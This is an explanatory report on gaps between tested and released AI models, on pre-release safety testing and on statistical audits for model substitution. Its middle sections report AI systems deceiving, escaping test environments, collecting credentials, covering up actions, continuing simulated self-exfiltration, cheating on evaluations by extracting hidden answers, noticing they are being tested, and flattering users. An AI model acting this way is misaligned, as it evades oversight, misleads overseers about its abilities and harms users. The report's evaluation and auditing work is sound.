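| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low | 76% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High | 88% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | Medium | 53% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | High | No valid score |

The 35-point gap between the two "low" rows reflects differences in computing as well as in the model. ARC Prize stated that every setting of the released o3 used less computing than the version it had tested in December, and each model scored 12 points more at the higher of its two scored settings than at the lower one. The 23-point gap between the preview's low setting and the released model's medium setting still has several causes. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and the released model could also interpret images. OpenAI also said that it had trained the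 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles.

To separate these causes, a tester would have to run both models with the same amount of computing. Customers could not do that, because OpenAI did not offer the released o3 with the level of computing used in December.

At the high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got about 30 of those (82%) right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier. At the medium setting, the model returned no answer to seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the preview's score.

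OpenAI disclosed the change on a livestream, where Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the production model for speed and practical use and that benchmark results might differ as a result. But the product kept the name o3, and anyone who relied on the December scores was using results from a model that OpenAI did not sell.

### Reflection 70B and its private service

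Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September 2024 as "the world's top open-source model". He said he had made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further, and he published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two days later Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, reported results far below Shumer's. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* adds that the published model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B.

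Shumer blamed the upload, saying that the files on Hugging Face were a mixture of several models and that the version on his company's own servers performed better (Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024) also reports this explanation). He gave selected testers access to a private service. Artificial Analysis got impressive results from it, though still below the original claims, but could not confirm which model it was testing. New weights then appeared on Hugging Face and again performed much worse than the private service, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*.

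Some users suspected that the service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, because its answers sometimes referred to Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the service, denied this in a report about a month after the launch. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024), he had found a bug in the code that scored the answers. Correcting it lowered the score on MATH, which consists of competition problems, from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics questions, from 99.2% to 95.2%. Two other scores fell by two to three points, and two rose slightly.

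The bug may explain why the original claims were too high, but not why Artificial Analysis, using its own tests, got better results from the private service than from the published files. Chaudhary also released weights, training data and code so that others could check his results. Sceptics replied that a month was long enough to train a new model that occasionally claimed to be Claude. There is no proof that this happened, but ruling it out would have required a trustworthy record, made in September, of which files the service was running.

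### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, then withdrew the announcement and republished it with different scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page. On one cybersecurity benchmark, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol, and that it was considering restoring the lower score.

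This error made Astra's lead over its predecessor look smaller, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to promote the new model. Some of the other changes favored Astra and some did not. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, dropped from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. On a health benchmark, two competing Anthropic models' scores rose.

The largest difference came from the harness, the set of tools a tester gives the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize benchmark, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Both scores came from ARC Prize, and each is correct for the harness used. A business that connects Astra to its own simpler tools should not expect the higher score.

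OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that its corrections were meant to reflect "available model performance". It also noted in its announcement that scores were "the maximum at any effort", so readers know that it chose the best setting but not what score to expect from a cheaper one. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the technical document for Astra did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed just before a launch, but wanted developers to report what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score.

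### How testers identify models now

Developers who want Arena to list a model's score before its release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, also requires them to commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again. These rules would have covered the experimental Maverick. But Arena describes no method for detecting a difference, so it may still depend on users noticing one, as they did in 2025.

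The same policy lets a developer choose a system prompt when Arena tests a public model. A prompt that encourages friendly, well-formatted answers could raise the model's rating, but customers who connect to the model directly might use it without that prompt. This permission does not appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers agents.

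Arena still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had recommended a published limit on the number of variants, for instance three at a time, and permanent publication of every score, but Arena adopted neither. In its reply to them, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Its policy now labels every model that collected votes before its release "preliminary", however many variants there were, but requires only "enough" new votes to remove the label.

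New votes reduce the effect of a lucky early rating. If 1,000 votes before release put a model 22 points too high, and Arena combines them with 2,000 unbiased votes collected afterwards, the excess falls to about 7 points. If the company has released a different, weaker model, the rating will also move towards the released model's true level, though more slowly than if Arena discarded the old votes.

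Epoch AI identifies models more precisely, by dated name and reasoning setting, as in "o4-mini-2025-04-16 with high reasoning effort". For FrontierMath, it publishes the prompt, the code, the limit of one million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per problem, and logs of the models' work on the public questions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the group addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

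Two testers can get different answers even when they use the same dated model name. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at the services that run models as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. Artificial Analysis therefore tests the same open weights separately at different hosting companies. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that it found surprising differences for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics exam. A low score from an outside tester therefore does not by itself show that a developer used a special version.

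Many published scores agree with independent ones. Epoch AI compared developers' results on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with its own measurements and found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it examined. Its measurements had standard errors of two to three percentage points, so Epoch AI could have missed a score overstated by about four points.

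## 2024 to 2026: safety tests run on AI models before the released version is final

Developers test an AI model while it is still unfinished to find out whether it is dangerous before customers get it. Engineers may keep training the model until shortly before launch, and they can change its system prompt and safeguards at any time. The tested version can therefore differ from the released one even if nobody picked a flattering variant. Developers usually report the test results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

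### When the tests take place

| Stage | Developer's tests | Outside tests | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under way | Repeated tests of snapshots | Occasional tests of an early snapshot | Weights, safeguards, system prompt |
| Last weeks before release | Tests of release candidates | A few weeks of access at most, in several recent cases | The same, usually by smaller amounts |
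| Release | System card published | Summaries published | Safeguards, system prompt |
| After release | Monitoring of real use | Tests by anyone with access | Everything, often under the same name |

The gap between test and release can last weeks. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI models handle long and difficult tasks, published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. METR's observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier. In another report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". The name suggests that a later version followed, but does not indicate how much the model changed.

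The right version to test also depends on the danger being measured. A tester who wants to learn whether a model could help somebody build a weapon should use a version that does not refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do and an attacker may find a way around them. Measuring how often customers would get dangerous help requires the deployed configuration, with its filters and system prompt. A developer therefore has good reason to test several versions, provided it reports which version produced each result.

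### The system card for OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, the predecessor of o3, in December 2024. According to the system card, o1 often did worse on tests than o1-preview, which customers had been using until then. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon explained that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well. These tests included the preparedness evaluations, in which OpenAI looks for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Roon wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

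Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under the released model's name. He found out after drafting a review of the system card. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive reply. He also could not tell which outside testers had tested the final version.

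When asked why OpenAI had not rerun the tests, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added that preparedness evaluations were meant more to certify that a model was not dangerous than to show off its abilities. A weaker checkpoint is the wrong sample for that purpose, because a model that follows instructions badly will fail many dangerous tasks that its successor may complete.

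OpenAI had rated o1 as low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and as medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if the released model deserved a medium rating in more areas, but he did not expect a high one. The ratings may well have been right, but OpenAI had described its preparedness results as "a lower bound for potential risks", so they could not show that the model was safe. In the same system card, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused the tools it had been given, which is another reason to expect more from o1 than its scores suggest.

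### Apollo's test of an early Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it hired Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked, but it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

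This advice is public because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) includes it. Other developers were disclosing less at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism in the preceding months for publishing system cards late or not at all.

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of this to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, and most of Apollo's scenarios used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left the only dataset with harmful system prompts out of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It did not think the omission was the only cause, so it made several other changes as well as restoring the data.

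The changes greatly reduced compliance with harmful system prompts in Anthropic's own tests. In one set of scenarios, the system prompt contained instructions to run a deceptive service, such as a medical advice app that promoted sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models did. The final model still occasionally followed harmful system prompts, but generally only if the attacker also wrote the beginning of its answers.

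When Anthropic published the card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, it believed the final model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models". Those audits are evidence of improvement. But Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, and it then relied on that assessment to decide that Apollo's findings no longer applied.

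Some faults also survived in the final model. When a scenario presented Opus 4 as having already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, the model generally continued the escape. Anthropic had added training against this only very late and reported that the behaviour was "still largely present". The company did not consider this an immediate threat, because it trusted its security and the model did not usually start such attempts.

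For dangerous abilities, Anthropic used a more cautious method. It tested several snapshots of the model, including "helpful-only" ones without safeguards or training to be harmless, as well as the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so Anthropic gave its decision makers every snapshot's scores. Picking the highest score makes a company's model look better on a leaderboard, but in a test for dangerous abilities it makes extra safeguards more likely. Testing only the earlier snapshots would miss a late improvement that made the released model more capable than any of them, so the release candidate needs testing too.

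### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 testers published results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, one was an early internal checkpoint with cyber abilities very close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the other was a much stronger version dated April. Anthropic gave the April version to participants in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Some benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, so people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were right about that checkpoint.

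The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a newer checkpoint in May. It uses two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. According to the institute, as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the newer checkpoint completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough measurement, and the 95% confidence interval for three successes runs from about 7% to 65%. But ten attempts can still reveal a large difference between checkpoints, because a model with a 30% success rate would fail all ten less than 3% of the time.

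The model's behaviour improved as its abilities grew. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes earlier versions that escaped from closed test environments, collected login credentials and covered up their actions. The final model did these things far less often. A report based only on early versions would therefore have understated what the released model could do and overstated how recklessly it would act. A developer cannot correct both errors by adding one safety margin to the old results.

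Using an early checkpoint can also distort a comparison with the next model. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and found that it generally outperformed "an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview". If that checkpoint was like the one Epoch AI describes, this is a weaker result than outperforming the version Glasswing participants had.

### What outside testers received in 2026

METR evaluated five leading models before their release between June and November 2026.

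| Model | Summary published | Version or access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Access over an API (a connection for other programs); 38 hard software tasks | Tasks too easy to show the most the model could do |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Score depended on how METR treated cheating |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Ten working days of API access | Evidence came mainly from Anthropic |
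| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Ten working days of API access | No assessment of the model's values or intentions |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | API access to an early snapshot | Observations from 23 September |

OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to testing what customers get. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed its restrictions. With these, a tester can measure both the product and the abilities that its refusals would hide. METR still could not give a simple score, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard tools. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts in a tester's own software can influence how often a model cheats,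 so testing the final checkpoint does not by itself ensure that the result applies when the model runs in other software.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. Such information gives an outside group a broader view than it could build in ten working days, but the group cannot independently establish which checkpoint produced each score.

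METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 might dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with the thresholds in its own policies. A reader who sees "independent evaluation" beside a model's name could easily assume that the evaluation covered much more.

The developers could also influence what METR published. For its three autumn summaries, METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

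OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the critical level of cybersecurity ability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, strengthened its protections against misuse, and added monitoring that can stop activity the user may not have authorised. At first, only a group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Tests run before these changes may still show what Astra can do, but OpenAI would have to measure refusals again afterwards, separately for the testers and other users.

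An unreleased configuration can also do harm. OpenAI concluded from later testing that its production safeguards would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, which implies that the model was running without them. Early testing therefore protects people even if the snapshot never reaches a customer, and Apollo had good reason to include internal use in its advice on Opus 4.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

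Anthropic gives separate names to two configurations of one model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the more permissive safeguards in Mythos as the only difference. The same arrangement applied to the previous pair, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls "two configurations" of its latest model at the time.

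Separate names help readers see which configuration a tester used. METR's summaries of the 5.1 and 5.2 releases are about Mythos, which is the better choice for measuring dangerous abilities because fewer safeguards interfere. It resembles the worst-case samples that certifiers accept for a family of building products, because if Mythos cannot do something, Fable's extra restrictions should not make it possible. But a Mythos test does not measure how effective Fable's safeguards are or how much they obstruct ordinary work.

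On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks performed through a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the loss to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic put both scores in one table and explained the gap in a footnote.

Fable's safeguards sometimes send a request to an older model, the fallback. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests on the 5.1 release ran on the fallback. Fable's customers are therefore using two models, and a tester who examined only the newer one could miss the weaker part of the product. The worst-case reasoning above can also fail if the fallback is easier to trick than Mythos.

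The description of a model's configuration can go out of date within days. Anthropic published the system card for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June and revised it on 11 June, partly because it had changed the safeguards against using the model to develop other leading AI models. The new safeguards handed such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic updated its description of the safeguards and removed a footnote about how models behaved with the earlier version. The edits it listed for this change altered only wording and added no test results.

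The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release also records a simpler mistake. Some charts used the name Mythos instead of Fable, and Anthropic corrected them two days later. Until then, readers of those charts would have credited one configuration with the other's results. The dated changelog lets readers see what was wrong in both cases.

### How far small changes move the results

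Changing one setting roughly halved Claude Opus 4's rate of harmful answers in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of prompts that clearly broke its rules, in several languages, and an automatic grader judged the answers. Opus 4 gave harmful answers 2.08% of the time with standard thinking and 1.06% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer. The weights were the same in both cases, and the difference is roughly twice what the margins of error would allow by chance. A company that tested the model with extended thinking but sold it with standard thinking would have understated the failure rate by about half.

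Anthropic's rerun with additional safeguards comes closer to a controlled experiment, because it changed one part of the configuration and kept the prompts. The new safeguards, which were mainly for biological risks, blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology prompts. Yet the overall share of harmful answers fell only from 1.57% to 1.24%, because most of the remaining failures concerned other subjects. Someone comparing only the two averages might have thought the change did little. Similarly, an update that removed the biology filter would raise the average by only a third of a percentage point, even though the most dangerous category would lose its protection.

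The shift was larger in coding tests. Across three sets of requests, some malicious and some only borderline, Opus 4 scored 88% for safety without safeguards and close to 100% with all of them. The safeguards included training as well as monitoring and steering after deployment, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

The comparisons between early and final Opus 4 have the same weakness to a greater degree, because Anthropic restored the missing dataset, changed its fine-tuning methods and continued training between the snapshots. The final model behaved much better, but the figures do not show how much a day of further training or a small additional dataset would change behaviour on its own. They also do not support a general rule that late changes rarely matter, since an early snapshot helped simulated customers look for weapons-grade nuclear material partly because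 its training omitted a single dataset.

Outsiders who have no record of which version was tested can only guess at the cause of low scores. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had made o1 worse by excessive quantization or by cutting its thinking time. Roon instead attributed the low scores to an earlier checkpoint. Testing the quantization explanation would have required running one checkpoint at two levels of precision with every other setting the same.

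Such an experiment needs many prompts if the effect is small. A tester needs about 2,300 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes only about 80 per version. Automated tests on the scale of Anthropic's can detect the smaller change, but a team of experts who spend an hour on each conversation will detect only the larger one.

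### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

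By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For a short time, the version in use therefore combined the new weights with a system prompt that OpenAI had written over the weekend.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, an effect that separate tests could not have revealed.

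But OpenAI had also tested the combination. The finished candidate did well in automated evaluations, and a small group of users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company overruled them. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Matching the tested version to the released one would therefore not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI needed either a test for sycophancy or more trust in the testers who had noticed a problem.

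OpenAI also communicated the update poorly. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it published system cards only for big new launches. It expected this update to be subtle, did not announce it proactively and gave too little detail in its release notes. A customer who had approved GPT-4o for a counselling service, for example, could have been switched to a different model overnight. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, explain their known limitations and treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch. Announcing an update does not settle whether anyone has to repeat the safety tests, and the legal rules differ on that question.

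### Early access and a final check

Developers have good reason to test early. If they find a fault weeks before launch, they can retrain the model instead of having to choose between delaying it and releasing it as it is. The best example is Opus 4, where tests of early snapshots led Anthropic to discover a missing dataset, and customers got a safer model than they would have if everyone had waited for the final version. Outside testers also need time to learn how a model uses its tools, as METR found with o1. If OpenAI and Anthropic could show outsiders only finished models, they might reasonably offer two days of access instead of ten.

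Early tests are weaker evidence for the release decision. Mowshowitz objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how long the company had kept o1 "locked", or unchanged, before releasing it. Repeating even some of the tests on the locked version would answer part of that objection.

Suppose an outside group sees deception in 30% of its runs on an early snapshot, and the developer then makes changes. The group runs the locked version 20 times and sees no deception. If the changes had done nothing, the chance of that result would have been only 0.08%, so they almost certainly reduced the deception. But the 95% upper bound on the remaining rate is about 14%, so 20 runs are far too few to show that deception has become rare, though they are enough to catch a failed fix or the wrong checkpoint.

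The objection that a final check takes too long is persuasive for some tests. Experts who try to extract weapons advice cannot start again after every change, and METR has to look for cheating before it can trust a score. If the final run finds a fault, the repair creates another version. The objection is weaker for automated tests, most of which Anthropic already repeats on each snapshot. For slower tests, the developer could lock the model and ask the outside group to repeat the scenarios in which the early version did worst, along with any that later changes might affect. Apollo's scenarios would have been an obvious choice for Opus 4. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which shows that a company can fit outside access to the finished model into a commercial timetable.

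A developer that decides not to rerun a test can at least name the checkpoint beside each result and state what changed afterwards. Anthropic did much of this for Apollo's findings, so readers could judge how far to trust the final model. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion among o1's readers by adding one sentence with this information.

Some models can recognise when they are being tested and, like a car with a defeat device, may behave differently as a result. Testing the final version does not solve this problem. *Overview* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit.

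## 2024 to 2026: checking from outside which AI model is being served

A system card that names the tested checkpoint helps customers only if they receive that checkpoint, and most customers can't inspect the model they are using. They send prompts through an API to the developer, or to another company that runs or resells the model, and get text back. The provider may serve a different model from the one it advertises (model substitution), usually because a smaller model costs less to run. It may also run the right weights at lower precision, or update the model without changing its name. Since 2024, researchers have built statistical tests to detect these differences from outside, mostly by analyzing the model's answers.

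### A statistical test of identity

A model normally picks each token at random according to computed probabilities, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Comparing two single answers therefore shows little. An auditor instead compares a batch of the service's answers with a batch from the stated model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, define the audit as a test of the hypothesis that the service's answers to a set of prompts have the same distribution as the stated model's. The auditor rejects the hypothesis if the two batches differ by more than chance would explain.

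An auditor can wrongly accuse an honest service (a false alarm) or clear a dishonest one (a miss). Auditors usually fix the false alarm rate in advance, often at 1% or 5%, and then judge a test by its detection rate, the share of real substitutions it catches.

### Why honest services differ

Requiring exactly P = Q is too strict, because the same weights can produce different results in different serving programs. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights through five serving programs and a reference program, on the same type of graphics processor and with random choice of tokens switched off. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.5% on school mathematics questions with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to break its rules also varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation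 came from default settings that differ between programs, and some came from tiny rounding differences, which can change one token and therefore the text the model continues from. Other combinations hardly differed, and a larger model's mathematics scores stayed within 0.1 points.

A single service can respond differently to the same prompt. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of its possible replies kept fluctuating. Computers process several customers' requests together, which slightly affects the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different processors. Replies also depend on how much randomness the company allows (the temperature), whether it penalises repetition, and what system prompt it adds.

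A service is honest if it runs the stated model in any allowed configuration. Statisticians call the hypothesis that the service is honest a composite null hypothesis, because it covers several configurations. The auditor compares the service with each allowed configuration and flags it only if it fails every comparison. If each comparison has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, so does the whole procedure, because an honest service matches one of the configurations and fails that comparison no more than 5% of the time. But the longer the list of allowed configurations, the more likely a substitute model is to resemble one of them closely enough to pass.

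### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between two sets of answers by a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count k. If y and y′ are answers from the stated model, z and z′ are answers from the service, and E means the average over many pairs, then

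MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources agree as often as answers from the same source, and the result is zero. Real samples rarely give exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance alone can produce. The auditor can estimate this by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recomputing the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, the test rejects the hypothesis that both sources run the same model at the 5% level.

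In trials with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, and the researchers accepted either precision as honest when they audited commercial services.

The researchers tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models, in summer 2024. The endpoints belonged to nine companies selling four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven did not match Meta's published weights at either precision. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers were also less varied than expected, which could be due to different sampling settings or different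 weights. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no audited company saw the results before publication.

### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone. An auditor who has the model's weights can compute the same numbers and compare them. When Cai and colleagues did this, the values shifted with the type of processor and the version of the serving software, so a small mismatch does not prove that the provider substituted another model. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 probabilities for each token, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none.

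Chauvin and colleagues do without the weights by comparing a service with its own past. They request one token in reply to "x", ten times at each of two dates, and average the log probability of every candidate token. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and m tokens appear in all, the test statistic is

S = (1/m) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Shuffling the requests between the two dates shows how large S can become by chance. The researchers tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small models. Some copies differed from the original by a single step of further training. An altered copy had a higher S than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test.

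The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At Fireworks, for example, they found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints. The method cannot show why an endpoint changed, or detect one that ran the wrong model from the start. It suits a regulator who has assessed a model once and needs to know when to recheck whether the assessment still applies. Only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies, returned the probabilities this method requires.

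### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses moderately obscure factual questions to check which model a reseller is serving. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and none answers very obscure questions consistently. On some questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a laboratory chemical, as 126°C.

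The auditor asks the developer's official API to propose facts, repeats the questions with different wording or settings, and keeps those with stable answers. Another round then measures how often the official model still disagrees with its own stored answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three of 224 answers changed, or 1.3%. Since three is a small number, the true rate could be higher, and the auditor uses the 99% upper confidence bound, which is about 4.4%. If k of the n answers from a reseller differ from the stored ones, the auditor calculates

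P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 0.044,

and flags the reseller if the result is below 5%. With 224 questions, this happens at 16 or more differences.

The test detected all 155 substitutions among 16 commercial models in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the substitute was more expensive. The more expensive models often gave the right answers too, but a company has little reason to cheat by substituting one. The test raised no false alarms in 16 controls, which, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, only shows that the false alarm rate is below about 17%. Another 28 controls in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which lowers the bound to about 7% if all 44 were independent.

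Fang and colleagues also ran honest endpoints with various system prompts, temperatures and added documents. Their own test raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while the MMD test raised 29. The comparison puts the MMD test at a disadvantage because it assumes that both sources use the same settings, but a reseller's customer often cannot know the settings. However, the new test also tolerates quantization. It flagged none of nine services that ran quantized models, so a pass is evidence about which model is answering but not about its precision.

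### Counting improbable answers

For models with published weights, the auditor can calculate how surprising an answer would be if the stated model had written it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the surprisal of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. Let sₜ be the surprisal of token t, Hₜ the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² its variance. The score for a whole answer is

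z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Answers from the stated model should have scores near zero, and few should exceed 3. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift the scores of all answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers with high scores. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, recalculates the scores, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor runs the stated model in 16 to 19 allowed configurations and takes the highest count that an honest service should rarely exceed. In the four test settings, the threshold was between five and eight answers out of 200.

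On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When the researchers removed repetition penalties and similar settings from the list of allowed settings, the rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% in one test setup. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even with the full list. Whether these failures are false alarms depends on whether the customer was promised the model without an added prompt.

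Mei and colleagues also recalibrated the MMD test for their full list of allowed configurations. Its false alarms almost disappeared, but with 200 requests it no longer detected a service that answered 10% of them with another model.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MMD between answers | Text from the service and from a reference copy | Under $1 per audit |
| Token probabilities over time | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
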